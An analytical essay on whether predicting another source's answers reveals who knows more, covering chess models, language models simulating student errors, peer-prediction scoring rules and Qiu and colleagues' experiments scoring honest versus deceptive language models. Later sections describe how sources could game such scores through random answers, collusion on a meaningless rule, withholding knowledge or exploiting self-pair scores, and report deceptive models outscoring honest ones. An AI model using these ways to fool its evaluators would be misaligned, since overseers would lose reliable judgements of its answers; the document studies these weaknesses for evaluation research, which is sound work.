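Strength mattered a little, since the strongest Stockfish and the strongest Leela each predicted people's moves better than their weaker versions did, even when the people were fairly weak players. But the version of Maia trained on the best players still matched the worst players' moves about 46 per cent of the time, as often as Leela did at its best. Letting Maia look ahead, which helps a program play well, lowered its accuracy at predicting people's moves by 5 to 10 percentage points.

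The comparison is somewhat unfair because the engines weren't designed to predict people. McIlroy-Young and colleagues treated an engine's own choice of move as its prediction, which is like treating Alice's answer as her prediction of Bob's. The results show that finding the best move is a poor way to predict a weaker player's mistakes, but a grandmaster who tried to predict a beginner's moves might still succeed.

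Prediction has since improved. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports results on a newer test of 884,049 positions from fast games. The original Maia matches 51.6 per cent of human moves, its successor Maia-2 52.0, GPT-3.5 (a language model not built for chess) 53.7, Allie (a model trained on records of human games) 55.9, and the paper's own Maia-3 57.1. No program can come close to 100, because people of the same rating often play different moves in the same position. Monroe and colleagues also used Maia-3's architecture in Leela, which became more than 100 rating points stronger. The same design can therefore learn to play well or to predict people, depending on which games it learns from.

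Knowing good moves helps in predicting what very good players will do. *Matilda* (Carlson, 2026) added Stockfish's evaluations to the 16 moves that Maia-3 ranked most likely in each position. For players rated above 3000 in fast games, this raised the share of moves predicted correctly from 60.1 to 66.1 per cent. The gain was largest where Maia-3's top-ranked move had a tactical flaw and the player avoided that move. Most positions from players rated below 2800 had no Stockfish evaluations, so the experiment can't show whether engine knowledge helps to predict weaker players.

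In the two-way test, Bob needs knowledge of the subject to predict Alice, who is better at it, just as predicting elite chess players takes knowledge of chess. Alice is predicting someone worse than herself, so she needs to be familiar with how people go wrong.

A single program can have both kinds of knowledge if somebody trains it for the purpose. The chess program Maia-2 takes a rating as part of its input and imitates players of that rating. *Playing Dumb* (Jiao, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) studied more than a million positions in which Maia-2 makes a serious mistake at a low rating and finds the best move at a high one. Simple classifiers could read 172 chess concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece, from the network's internal state with about 96 per cent accuracy, whatever the rating. Retraining only the network's last layer raised its share of best moves at the lowest ratings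 from 14.4 to 82.8 per cent. Maia-2 thus reproduces a beginner's mistake while still holding much of the information that a better player would use, which is close to what the theory assumes about Alice.

### Language models and students' mistakes

Language models have read many wrong answers as well as textbooks, so we might expect them to resemble Maia-2 more than Stockfish. In *Do LLMs Make Mistakes Like Students?*, Liu, Sonkar and Baraniuk (2025) studied 3,202 multiple-choice questions, each with three wrong options and a record of how real students had answered. When the smallest model got a question wrong, it picked the students' most common mistake about 51 per cent of the time, and larger models did so up to 59 per cent of the time. Choosing a wrong option at random would match the students' most common mistake 33 per cent of the time.

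The larger models therefore made mistakes slightly more like students', but fewer of them. The smallest model got 1,781 questions wrong, and one with six times as many parameters got 1,078 wrong. A model that makes no mistakes can't predict students' mistakes from its own. Liu and colleagues also checked whether models give higher probabilities to the wrong options that students prefer. For the larger models, the correlations were only about 0.28 to 0.37.

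Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, asked models to predict directly. They showed 21 models or model settings a set of exam questions along with the right answers, and asked how hard students would find each one. The questions came from American medical licensing exams, the SAT and Cambridge English reading tests. These are the average correlations with the real difficulty for four of the models, next to how often each answered the questions correctly:

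| Model | Correlation with real difficulty | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Llama2-7B | 0.04 | 43% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 0.24 | 73% |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.44 | 91% |
| GPT-5 | 0.34 | 95% |

More capable models made better predictions up to a point, but GPT-5, which answered the most questions correctly, was worse than GPT-4.1 at predicting how students would do. The more advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. On the medical exam, more than 90 per cent of the models could answer 70 per cent of the questions that students found hardest.

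Li and colleagues then told the models to act as weak students, which usually changed their accuracy by less than one percentage point. On SAT mathematics, for example, GPT-5's score fell only from 92.4 to 91.4 per cent. Li and colleagues call this the curse of knowledge, but a model that doesn't answer like a weak student when told to might still predict a weak student's answers if asked. Averaging GPT-5's difficulty ratings over several such roles raised the correlation to 0.47. The researchers attribute this to averaging out noise, not to successful imitation.

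The models in this study had no examples of students' work to learn from, and training on mistakes helps. *Learning to Make MISTAKEs* (Ross and Andreas, 2025) describes a method that generates wrong answers together with the misconceptions that would produce them, checks that the two fit, and trains a model on the results. The trained models were better at predicting the answer a student with a particular misconception would give, and at working out the misconception from the answer. As in chess, what a model learned from seems to matter more than how good it is at the subject. The models in both comparisons date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better or worse.

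### The informed dissenter

A source who predicts the other's mistakes well without knowing more is a more serious problem for the judge, because the test then gives a wrong verdict instead of none.

Suppose someone wants to know who wrote Shakespeare's plays. A scholar of Elizabethan theatre says William Shakespeare of Stratford, and an amateur historian says the Earl of Oxford. The amateur can predict the scholar's answer because everybody knows the standard view. The scholar has never taken much interest in the alternatives and guesses that the amateur's candidate is Francis Bacon, so you would choose the amateur by this test.

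The judge can't tell this case from the question about which state is closest to Africa. But the people who say Florida lack a fact, while the scholar is only unfamiliar with a theory she has good reason to ignore. Carol had Bob's evidence when she trusted a worthless clue of her own, but the amateur may not have the scholar's evidence, since knowing her conclusion is enough to predict her answer.

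A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence is. Suppose that one in ten people who reject a standard view are right. Of those who are right, 95 per cent can say what the standard view is, and of those who are wrong, 90 per cent can. Suppose also that defenders of the standard view fail to name the alternative equally often in both cases. By Bayes' rule, the chance that a dissenter who wins the test is right is

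(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.9) ≈ 10.5 per cent

The judge has learned almost nothing. If he forgets how rarely dissenters are right and follows the test, he will side with them nearly every time their opponents haven't read them. Similarly, in the survey about the rolling circle, the test favoured every unpopular answer over 3, including the wrong ones.

The problem is worst when one view is famous and the other obscure. Two specialists who have read the same literature but disagree about a new question are in a more equal position.

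### Passing as someone else

The sociologists Harry Collins and Robert Evans have studied this kind of familiarity with what they call the *Imitation Game*. A judge who belongs to some group sends typed questions to two hidden people, one who also belongs to the group and one who is pretending to, and then has to say which is which.

In experiments that Collins, Evans and colleagues published in 2006, colour-blind people were good at passing as people with normal colour vision, but people without perfect pitch, the ability to name a note on hearing it, were bad at passing as people who have it. Collins and Evans attribute the difference to exposure, because colour-blind people spend their lives among others who talk about colours, while most people rarely hear anyone discuss what perfect pitch is like.

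Collins also tried the game himself. He had spent years studying the physicists who search for gravitational waves, though he was not a physicist. He and a gravitational-wave physicist answered the same questions, and nine other physicists read both sets of answers. Seven couldn't tell which set was the physicist's, and two chose Collins's.

These results suggest that the two-way test can favour the less knowledgeable source. Colour-blind people don't know more than others about what colour a tomato is, but they can often predict what others will say about it. Someone with normal vision may have no idea which colours a colour-blind person confuses. A judge who applied the test to a dispute about a tomato's colour could therefore easily choose the colour-blind source. That source really is better at predicting the other's answers, but this is because colour-blind people have had to listen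 to how others describe colours, while others haven't had to listen to them.

The Imitation Game requires more than memorised answers, because the judge can ask anything. Someone who had learned only the conclusions of gravitational-wave physics would soon give himself away. Collins had what he and Evans call *interactional expertise*, the ability to talk fluently about a specialism without being able to practise it. This is a form of knowledge, and a judge might reasonably give it some weight. But someone can understand perfectly how a group thinks and still be wrong about the questions on which they disagree.

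The economist Bryan Caplan proposed a political version, the *Ideological Turing Test*, in 2011. Paul Krugman, another economist, had said that liberals could explain what conservatives think, but conservatives could not do the same for liberals. Caplan suggested testing this by having people on each side try to pass as members of the other. He considered success a sign of objectivity and wisdom.

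Graham, Nosek and Haidt (2012) tested something similar in *The Moral Stereotypes of Liberals and Conservatives*. More than 2,000 Americans answered a questionnaire about morality, either as themselves or as a typical liberal or conservative would. People of all political views exaggerated the differences between the two sides. Contrary to Krugman's claim, liberals were the least accurate, even when describing other liberals.

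Few people would conclude from this that conservatives are right about morality. The questionnaire measured how well people know each other's opinions, and one side might know more about the other for many reasons. If its members often work or study among opponents, for example, they will hear the opponents' views whether or not their own are any good. Caplan's interpretation is more plausible for an individual who has worked to understand a view she could have ignored. Even then, passing the test shows that she isn't rejecting a caricature, but her reasons for rejecting the real view could still be bad.

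### Asking questions with no published answers

The judge can reduce the dissenter's advantage by asking a question neither side has published an answer to. The amateur historian has read that scholars credit Shakespeare with the plays, but he hasn't read what this scholar would say about an unsigned poem the judge found in an archive. To predict her answer, he would have to know how she dates a text and what she counts as evidence of authorship, and she would have to know the same about him to predict his.

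With puzzles, the judge can easily test whether a source understands a mistake or has only memorised it, by changing the numbers. Asked how many turns a circle of radius 2 makes as it rolls around the outside of a circle of radius 7, Alice says 4½ and expects Bob to say 3½. Having memorised that people say 3 when the answer is 4 would not help much with this version. If the sources are language models, the judge has to use questions that were not in their training text, including when one model predicts another's mistakes.

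Fresh questions prevent a source from relying on remembered answers, but it can still predict the other's mistakes by understanding the other's method. Suppose the small circle rolls around the *inside* of the large one. It makes 7/2 − 1 = 2½ turns. A source who has learned to divide the radii and add one will say 4½, and will correctly predict that Bob, who only divides, says 3½. If Bob expects the source to agree with him, the test picks the source over Bob although both are wrong. Collins could probably have predicted physicists' answers to fresh questions too.

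To deal with unequal exposure, the judge could have each source study the other's case before predicting. After a week with books about the Earl of Oxford, the scholar should be able to predict the amateur about as well as he predicts her. If her predictions are still much worse, his case may contain something she doesn't understand, or he may be making up his answers as he goes along. The judge could check for the second by asking another supporter of the Oxford theory to predict the amateur. If that person can't do it either, the scholar's failure is weak evidence about her knowledge.

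A judge could also ask one source what would change the other's mind. Similarly, according to *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), a faithful simulation of a student should move from a wrong answer to the right one only when the teacher's feedback addresses the misconception behind the mistake. In the rolling circle problem, the judge could give Alice two hints, one about the lengths of the two circumferences and one about the path of the small circle's centre, and ask which would make Bob abandon 3. If Alice knew only that people say 3, she would have to guess. The judge could then check her answer by showing Bob the hints one at a time.

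None of this shows whether the better predictor is right. To find out, the judge needs questions from the same field whose answers he can look up. He can take the ones on which the sources disagree and count how often the better predictor was correct. With twenty such questions, a source who predicts perfectly but is right in only 40 per cent of disagreements has about an 87 per cent chance of being right on no more than half. For the original Alice, who is right in about 73 per cent, the chance is about 3 per cent. The count is useful only if the questions the judge can check resemble the one he can't, and they may not if he can check only the easy ones.

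## How sources can cheat the test, and scoring rules that reward honesty

So far Alice and Bob have answered honestly, since they had nothing to gain by lying. But if a developer trains models to win the two-way prediction test, the models will learn whatever strategy wins it, and answering honestly is not the best strategy.

### Answering at random

Suppose each source gains a point for predicting the other's answer and loses a point when its own answer is predicted. Qiu and colleagues discuss this rule in their slides and explain that a source can beat it by predicting the other honestly but answering the real question at random.

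In the original example, Alice has Bob's 60 per cent clue and an 80 per cent clue of her own. If both are honest, she always predicts his answer correctly and he predicts hers correctly 56 per cent of the time, so on average she gains 0.44 points per question and he loses the same amount. If Bob instead answers by tossing a coin, but still predicts that Alice will agree with his clue, he is still right about her 56 per cent of the time. She can predict the coin only half the time, so he now gains an average of 0.06 points per question. The two-way test picks him on 0.56 × 0.5 = 28 per cent of questions and her on 22 per cent.

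The test also does very badly when it picks Bob. If Alice keeps predicting that he will follow his clue, the test picks him only when both her clues point to one answer and his coin gives the other. In those cases, she is right six times out of seven.

Alice can toss a coin too. These are her average points per question, and Bob's are the same with the opposite sign:

| | Bob is honest | Bob tosses a coin |
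|---|---|---|
| Alice is honest | +0.44 | −0.06 |
| Alice tosses a coin | +0.50 | 0 |

Each source does better by flipping a coin, whatever the other does. If both flip coins, the test picks each source a quarter of the time and the judge learns nothing.

If the sources are language models, the judge could catch a model that answers at random by asking a fresh copy of it the same question. But a model could instead follow a fixed rule that has nothing to do with the question's content, such as saying yes when the question has an even number of letters. Its answers would be consistent, but the other source still couldn't predict them without knowing the rule.

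### Paying for agreement

A judge could instead pay sources for giving the same answer as somebody else. That would discourage them from tossing a coin, but it would also discourage experts from giving correct answers that few others would give. Suppose a woman knows that Maine is the closest state to Africa, and expects 90 per cent of people to say Florida and 5 per cent to say Maine. If she gets a dollar for matching a randomly chosen person, she earns 90 cents on average by saying Florida and 5 cents by saying Maine. Kong and Schoenebeck similarly note that when students grade essays, their grades may agree more if everyone just checks the grammar.

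Waggoner and Chen (2013), in *Information Elicitation Sans Verification*, analysed payment for agreement in general. Their best-known example is the ESP Game, in which two players see the same picture and score when both type the same word. It has been used to label more than a hundred million images. Waggoner and Chen prove that such games can elicit common knowledge, which is enough for recognising a dog in a picture. Common knowledge means what all the players know, all know that they all know, and so on.

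Private knowledge can disappear completely from the answers, as another of their examples shows. There are three possible situations, with probabilities of 40, 35 and 25 per cent. The right answer is "star" in the first and "triangle" in the other two. Alice can tell whether she is in the first situation, so she always knows the answer. Bob can only tell whether he is in the third. If he isn't, star is slightly more likely than triangle, so an honest Bob says star. When Alice knows that the answer is triangle, there is a 35/60 = 58 per cent chance that they are in the second situation, where Bob says star, so she does better to say star as well. Bob's best reply is then to say star every time, so both say star even in the third situation, where both are certain that the answer is triangle.

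*Peer Prediction with Heterogeneous Tasks* (2016) notes that adjusting the payment for how common each answer is can reduce the problem. If people who don't know the answer would expect 93 per cent to say Florida and 3 per cent to say Maine, the judge can divide the $1 payment for a match by the expected share for that answer. A match on Florida then pays $1.08 and a match on Maine pays $33.33. The woman who knows the answer expects slightly more people to say Maine, 5 per cent, because if it is right, some of them will know it. She therefore earns $1.67 on average by saying Maine and 97 cents by saying Florida. This payment rewards her when her answer raises the probability of somebody else's, and the schemes below build on this.

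### Paying more for what is harder to know

Kong and Schoenebeck pay separately for each level of expertise. They measure a person's contribution by *mutual information*, which is how much learning one thing improves, on average, the logarithmic score of a forecast of another. In their essay example, a grader who assesses length, writing and quality shares 0.9305 units of information with another such grader, while one who assesses only length and writing shares 0.9190. Assessing quality therefore adds only about 1 per cent, which is too little to motivate a student to do it.

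So Kong and Schoenebeck first remove whatever the easier observations already predict, which leaves information about essays that are good but carelessly written, or bad but polished. A careful grader contributes 0.0115 units of this remaining information, and one who checks only the writing contributes 0.0041. The payment multiplies the remaining information by about 424, the information about writing by 0.56, and the information about length by almost zero. The careful grader therefore earns about 5 and the other earns 1.86. Careful grading takes 5 units of effort each for two of the ten graders and 10 each for the other eight. The payment just covers the effort of the first two, but the other eight do better not to grade at all.

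They also have a version for a single question. Each person reports what they noticed and forecasts what others noticed at each level, and forecasts about harder levels earn more. To discourage people from lying about what they noticed, the scheme penalizes anyone whose forecasts differ from those of someone who reported noticing the same things.

All this requires the judge to know which kind of information is worth more. He knows this for essays, but when he has two rival answers to a question he doesn't understand, it is close to what he was trying to find out. Kong and Schoenebeck offer a version that learns the levels from the answers. It ranks one method above another if somebody who uses the first can also supply the results of the second, which is the asymmetry behind the two-way test. But their analysis assumes an unlimited number of tasks. They also concede that less sophisticated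 people could agree to report something irrelevant, such as the third letter of the third word. A careful reader would not know they were doing this, so the assumption that experts know what others believe would fail.

### A third-party predictor

The coin-tosser wins because he makes two reports, an answer and a prediction, and can be honest in one while cheating in the other. In *Two Strongly Truthful Mechanisms for Three Heterogeneous Agents Answering One Question* (Schoenebeck and Yu, 2023), the sources give only their answers. A third-party predictor, called the expert, states probabilities for one person's answer, then sees another person's answer and revises those probabilities. The person whose answer the predictor sees is paid for the improvement in the prediction. Here "source" means only that person, and the other person is the *target*.

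Qiu and colleagues use language models in all three roles. The source's score is

log P(target's answer | source's answer) − log P(target's answer)

To get the first probability, they show the predictor three earlier questions with both models' answers, then the new question with the source's answer, and measure the probability it assigns to the target's exact text. For the second probability, they leave out everything the source wrote. They add up the scores over all targets, and over all predictors if there are several. The predictor's own score is the sum of the two logarithms, which would reward it for giving its real probabilities.

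Suppose the original Alice and Bob each answer yes or no. Before seeing any answers, the predictor gives each of Alice's possible answers a 50 per cent chance. After seeing Bob's answer, it gives a 56 per cent chance that hers is the same. If it is, Bob scores ln(0.56/0.50) = 0.113. If it isn't, he scores ln(0.44/0.50) = −0.128. His average score is 0.0072 if he answers honestly. If he tosses a coin and the predictor still treats his answers as honest, the two outcomes are equally common and his average is −0.0073. If the predictor detects the coin tossing, it ignores his answers and he scores zero, so he no longer gains by tossing a coin in either case.

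### When honesty is the best policy

Theorem 1 in Qiu and colleagues' paper, which follows Schoenebeck and Yu's proof, assumes that every source has a personal answer and that the sources and predictors share a common prior about how these answers are related. If they all want the highest expected score, honesty is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody can expect to gain by lying as long as everyone else is honest. The reason is the *data-processing inequality*. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Scoring Rules! Statistical and Strategic Alignment for Text Evaluation Metrics*, explain that rewriting an answer can't increase the information it shares with another answer, provided that whoever rewrites it knows nothing about the other answer beyond what the original reveals.

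Real predictors only estimate the probabilities, so the guarantee might not hold in practice. Xu and colleagues tested several scores of this type on peer reviews, summaries and answers to questions. They altered the texts in ways meant to raise a score without adding content, such as appending empty sentences. The scores were much harder to inflate this way than the grades a language model gave the texts directly, although the model's grades agreed best with human ratings.

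According to Theorem 1, there is also no other equilibrium that gives anyone a higher score. The proof supports this for the sources but not for the predictor. If every source always said yes, that would be an equilibrium too, and the predictor would get the highest possible score because it would never be wrong.

Honesty here means giving one's own answer, even if it is false. The scores also don't depend on what the words mean. If every source said yes for no and no for yes, all the scores would stay the same, and a judge who took the answers literally would be wrong whenever the sources' own answers were right. According to Schoenebeck and Yu, no scheme that works without knowing the prior can reward honest answers strictly more than this relabelling.

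More seriously, the theorem assumes that a source knows nothing beyond her personal answer. Alice also knows Bob's clue. If she repeats it instead of giving her own answer, she matches him every time and averages 0.113 instead of 0.0072. Once the predictor accounts for this, she gets ln(1/0.5) = 0.693. So a one-word answer again rewards the expert for saying Florida when one source has all the other's information, which is the case that motivates the two-way test.

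She has less reason to do this if she can explain her answer. "Maine, though most people say Florida" gives the predictor both her own answer and the common mistake. The answers in Qiu and colleagues' experiments were typically several hundred words long and included the reasoning, so a model could earn credit for describing a common mistake without making it.

### Large and varied groups

Theorem 2 drops the common prior. Instead, the priors of all sources and predictors come independently from one population, and two limits apply. I₀ limits how strongly one person's answer can change the probability of another's, and L₀ limits how far people can differ about the probability of any answer. Qiu and colleagues state that honesty is then approximately an equilibrium, with probability at least 1 − δ, if the number of sources and the number of predictors are each at least

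16(I₀ + L₀)/ε × log((I₀ + L₀)/ε + |A|/δ)

where |A| is the number of possible answers. "Approximately" means that nobody can expect to gain more than ε by lying. The idea is that a lie designed for one listener is less useful against a varied crowd.

The guarantee is loose. If a question has four options and nobody ever gives any option less than a 1 per cent chance, I₀ and L₀ can each be as high as about 4.6. For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula then requires about 7,500 sources and 7,500 predictors, and 0.1 is far more than the 0.0072 that Bob earned by being honest. The proof also refers to a condition with ε² where the theorem has ε, and ε² would require even larger groups. Smaller groups may do well in practice, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. But language models from a few developers, trained on much the same text, are far from being independent draws from a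 varied population.

### The same score in both directions

None of this tells the judge whether Alice or Bob knows more. By the definition of conditional probability,

P(t | s) / P(t) = P(s and t) / (P(s) × P(t)) = P(s | t) / P(s)

so the score is the same if source and target change places. Alice helps the predictor with Bob exactly as much as Bob helps it with Alice. In the yes-or-no example both average 0.0072, though she is right 80 per cent of the time and he is right 60.

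Qiu and colleagues give a different intuition. They write that a well-informed source can teach the predictor to simulate a less informed target, while a less informed source can't help it predict a well-informed one. To test this, let Alice report both clues in full while Bob reports his one:

| Source | Target's report | Probability before | Probability after | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | Bob's clue | 50% | 100% | 0.693 |
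| Bob | Alice's two clues, which agree | 28% | 56% | 0.693 |
| Bob | Alice's two clues, which conflict | 22% | 44% | 0.693 |

The intuition is correct about the "after" column, since Alice's report makes Bob's completely predictable, while his leaves hers uncertain. But the score measures the improvement in prediction, and each report doubles the probability of the other.

Schoenebeck and Yu use this symmetry to design a second scheme that pays the target instead of the source, with the same guarantee of honesty.

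The judge could compare the "after" probabilities instead. The slides contain a simplified scheme that does so, adding up the probability of each target's answer given each source's, without subtracting anything. But the two probabilities are linked:

log P(Bob's answer | Alice's) − log P(Alice's answer | Bob's) = log P(Bob's answer) − log P(Alice's answer)

With only two sources, this comparison therefore favours whichever answer the predictor expected less. On the rolling circle puzzle, it would rank 4 above 3, but it would also rank 2, 6 and 9 above 3, and an absurd answer higher still. Subtracting log P(target's answer) stops a source from winning by being unpredictable, but it also removes the asymmetry that the judge wanted to use.

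Other scoring rules aren't symmetric, but they again let a source move ahead by adding a meaningless coin toss to its report. Schoenebeck and Yu use a version of the Brier score equal to twice the probability of the actual answer minus the sum of the squares of all the probabilities. With this score, Alice's full report earns 0.50 on average and Bob's earns 0.254, so she ranks higher. If Bob adds the result of a coin toss to his report, he becomes harder to predict, so Alice's score falls to 0.250 while his doesn't change, and he ranks higher. With the logarithmic score, both would have stayed at 0.693.

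### What could produce a ranking

One possible way to cheat comes from an accident of the algorithm. The plain version in Qiu and colleagues' paper scores every pair of sources, including each source paired with itself. A coherent predictor gives an answer a probability of 1 once it has been shown that answer, so a self-pair scores −log P(own answer), where P is the probability it gave the answer beforehand. An answer with a probability of 50 per cent scores 0.69, and one with a probability of 1 per cent scores 4.6. With two sources, the scores from the real pair cancel, so the less expected answer wins. The proof of Theorem 1 and the paper's second algorithm both leave out self-pairs, so the guarantee of honesty doesn't cover them. A program that includes them may produce a ranking that reflects which model wrote the longer or stranger answer.

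A third source is a better tie-breaker. Suppose Dan has an independent clue that is right 60 per cent of the time. Alice's answer matches his on 56 per cent of questions, and Bob's matches his on 52 per cent. Summed over the pairs, Alice's score is 0.0144, and Bob's and Dan's are 0.0080 each. Alice comes first because her answers predict Dan's better than Bob's do. This ranking is sound when one source has all the other's information and reports it in full, because Kong and Schoenebeck's lemma then guarantees that the first source helps at least as much as the other in predicting any third person. In other cases, the ranking shows which source has most in common with the rest of the group, and what they share may be a mistake.

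The predictor may also be incoherent, because a language model produces P(t | s) and P(s | t) from separate prompts and nothing forces them to be consistent. Given Alice's clear explanation, a small model might raise the probability of Bob's answer from 50 to 80 per cent, but given Bob's muddled one, it might raise the probability of hers only from 50 to 60. Alice would score 0.47 and Bob 0.18. No coherent predictor could produce this difference, but the result might still be useful if better answers are easier to learn from. Only experiments can show whether they are, because the theorems don't cover this.

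### What only one source knows

Alice scored 0.693 by reporting both clues. She would have scored the same by reporting only Bob's clue and withholding her better one, provided the predictor understood what she was doing, because the better clue doesn't help anyone predict Bob once they have his.

Waggoner and Chen prove that other formulas have this problem too. If one player knows something and the others have no information, the others' answers are the same whatever she has seen. When a scheme pays only according to the answers, any answer that is best for her in one situation is therefore best in every other. Such a scheme can't make the truth strictly better for her unless the designer knows or assumes something about what the participants know. Paying everyone a fixed amount would remove the reason to lie, but also the reason to make an effort.

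Qiu and colleagues propose making the group large and varied, so that Alice can never rule out that someone else knows what she knows. Dan's clue, for example, has some connection with the truth, so Alice's second clue helps to predict him. Reporting both clues earns her 0.0076 from Dan, compared with 0.0008 for reporting Bob's clue alone. Honesty now gives her the higher total, but only by about 1 per cent. If revealing the second clue took any effort or risk, she might well keep it to herself. Some knowledge also has no connection with anyone else's answers. If Alice is the first person to notice a flaw in a proof that everyone accepts, even a very large group may give her no reason to mention it.

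### Sources that work together

Theorem 1 says that nobody gains by lying alone. It doesn't consider two sources who agree on a lie.

Suppose Bob and Dan ignore what the questions ask and say yes whenever the third letter of the third word is a vowel. The predictor hasn't learned their rule, but it has learned from earlier questions that they always give the same answer. Seeing one man's answer now raises the probability it assigns to the other's from 50 to 100 per cent, so each scores 0.693, about 96 times what Bob scored with Alice when he answered honestly. Alice's answers are unrelated to theirs, so she scores zero and the judge concludes that she knows least. Theorem 1 doesn't rule this out, because its model assumes the sources have nothing to coordinate on except their personal answers. If the predictor learned the rule, it could predict both men's answers from the question alone and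 their scores would fall to zero, but a weak predictor may never learn it.

Even without an agreement, sources can settle into giving reports that carry no information. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016) describe these uninformative equilibria as a long-standing concern in peer prediction. Waggoner and Chen show that nearly every scheme has one, because if everyone else ignores the question, nobody gains by thinking about it. Third-party scoring at least makes this unattractive, since sources who always say the same thing score zero. The original peer prediction method didn't, and Schoenebeck and Yu cite an online experiment in which participants coordinated on the reports that paid best instead of telling the truth. Schoenebeck and Yu's own scheme balances the payments so that everyone together earns twice the predictor's improvement, which makes honesty the best policy for the group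 as well. Qiu and colleagues dropped this balance to make the scores more stable for evaluation.

Their remedy for collusion is again a large and varied group, perhaps including people as well as models, so that conspirators can't count on meeting each other. In the slides, they describe their remedies for collusion and unshared knowledge as heuristics and ask for better ones. The paper leaves collusion as an open problem, and in one of its experiments, deceptive models outscored honest ones when at least half the group was deceptive.

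Waggoner and Chen also mention occasionally including a participant whom the judge trusts to be honest. Doing this in one round in a thousand may be enough to steer well-meaning people towards a good equilibrium, but it wouldn't stop Bob and Dan. Bob scores 0.693 if he and his partner both follow the conspirators' rule, 0.0072 if both are honest, and zero if only one of them is honest. He would therefore do better to cheat unless about 99 per cent of his partners were honest.

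## Experiments with language models

Qiu and colleagues tested third-party scoring on language models with 37,079 questions from 85 domains, including mathematics, law and general knowledge. They rewrote multiple-choice questions so that models had to answer in their own words, and used the answer keys only to check the results. The models giving answers had up to 405 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a neural network, whose count is a rough measure of its size), while the predictors had between 135 million and 7 billion.

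The sources in these experiments never predict each other, so the results are only indirect evidence for the two-way prediction test. They can show that the relations between answers can be used to tell which source is honest or well informed, but they can't show that a more knowledgeable model can predict another's mistakes.

### Undoing training in deception

In the training experiment, Qiu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta, on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. They then tried to restore its accuracy without using any right answers. Four copies of Llama, one of them instructed to deceive, answered the questions, and a predictor with 135 million parameters scored their answers. Qiu and colleagues used 120,000 pairs of answers to train the damaged model to prefer high-scoring answers to low-scoring ones, and it regained most of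 its lost accuracy.

For comparison, they had a model grade each answer directly from 1 to 10 and built the pairs from the grades. This worked less well, even when the grader had about 50 times as many parameters as the predictor.

Applying the same training to an ordinary Llama made little difference, so the method restored honesty without adding knowledge. The make-up of the group may also have helped, since three of the four copies were honest and a reward for resembling the others would have pushed the model in the same direction. Qiu and colleagues acknowledged this concern about their scores and repeated some of the scoring experiments with three honest and three deceptive models from three different families. Small predictors still did better than large ones, but this check covered only the scoring, not the training.

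### Small predictors and large deceivers

Qiu and colleagues tested resistance to deception by instructing some copies of the same model to be informative and others to write false but extremely convincing answers. They automatically removed any admission of falsehood from the false answers, then checked how well the scores predicted which answers were honest.

The scores worked better as the sources got larger relative to the predictor, and they still worked when the sources were more than 100 times its size. A model that judged the answers directly did worse than random guessing against deceptive models 5 to 20 times its size. The pattern also held for a model that had learned to mislead people during training on human feedback, without being told to.

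A weaker predictor works better, which seems odd. Qiu and colleagues compare the predictor to a juror who tries to predict a defendant's answer with an informant's help. A juror as capable as the defendant can work out most of the answer alone, so the informant hardly matters. A much weaker juror has to rely on the informant, so an honest informant helps a lot and earns a high score, while a dishonest one does a lot of damage and earns a low score.

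In an invented example, a strong juror gives the defendant's answer a 90 per cent chance unaided, 95 per cent after honest testimony and 88 per cent after a lie. The informant scores ln(0.95/0.90) = 0.05 for honesty and ln(0.88/0.90) = −0.02 for lying. If a weak juror starts at 50 per cent and moves to 90 after honest testimony or 20 after a lie, the informant scores 0.59 or −0.92, so lying lowers the score far more. This assumes that the defendant is honest. If the defendant and the informant both lie in the same way, a juror who depends on the informant will reward the lie.

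Size doesn't explain everything, though. In another experiment, one honest and one deceptive copy of the same model answered each question. These are the shares of questions on which the honest copy scored higher, for three of the models that served as sources:

| Predictor | Mistral-7B as source | Qwen2.5-7B as source | Qwen2.5-0.5B as source |
|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM-360M | 71.7% | 78.5% | 71.3% |
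| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 74.4% | 80.3% | 66.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 78.8% | 76.9% | 68.6% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 70.2% | 44.3% | 50.1% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |
| Mistral-7B | 53.1% | 67.3% | 57.8% |

Guessing would be right 50 per cent of the time. The smallest predictors did well, but Qwen2.5-7B did about as well, even when the sources were a fourteenth of its size. Qwen2.5-3B favoured the deceptive copy of a larger model from its own family. Qiu and colleagues advise testing several predictors on questions with known answers and keeping the best. They also found that groups of predictors tended to do better than their best single member.

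If the predictor's probabilities had been consistent, the two copies would have received equal scores. The honest copy's lead must therefore come from inconsistent probabilities or, if the program counted them, from the scores each answer gets for predicting itself. A lead from these self-prediction scores would be a poor reason to trust the result, since a deceptive model could raise its score by writing more.

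The number of deceivers also matters. With four copies of Llama as sources and Mistral-7B as the predictor, a single deceptive copy scored below the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored above them. The deceivers had not coordinated, but their answers helped predict each other because all of them came from copies of one model following the same instruction.

With SmolLM-360M as the predictor, honest answers generally scored higher than deceptive ones, and the results became mixed only when three of the four copies were deceptive. Even then, a copy that switched from honesty to deception while the others stayed the same would generally have lowered its score. A small predictor may therefore offer some protection against a deceptive majority, but Qiu and colleagues don't treat the problem as solved.

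### Honest mistakes

If both sources are honest, the judge needs to know which of them is right. Qiu and colleagues tested this with sources of 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. The table shows the correlation between an answer's score and whether it was correct:

| Size of predictor or judge | Scored by prediction | Judged directly |
|---|---|---|
| 135 million | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 360 million | 0.10 | −0.01 |
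| 0.5 billion | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1 billion | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3 billion | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7 billion | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Wrong answers tended to score higher than right ones with the two largest predictors, which were about as capable as the sources. The largest model got the best overall result by judging directly.

Qiu and colleagues say that the correlations are low because the score is continuous while an answer is simply right or wrong, but this can't be the main reason. If the scores followed a bell curve and perfectly separated right answers from wrong ones, and half the answers were right, the correlation would still be about 0.80. Their explanation also can't account for the two negative correlations.

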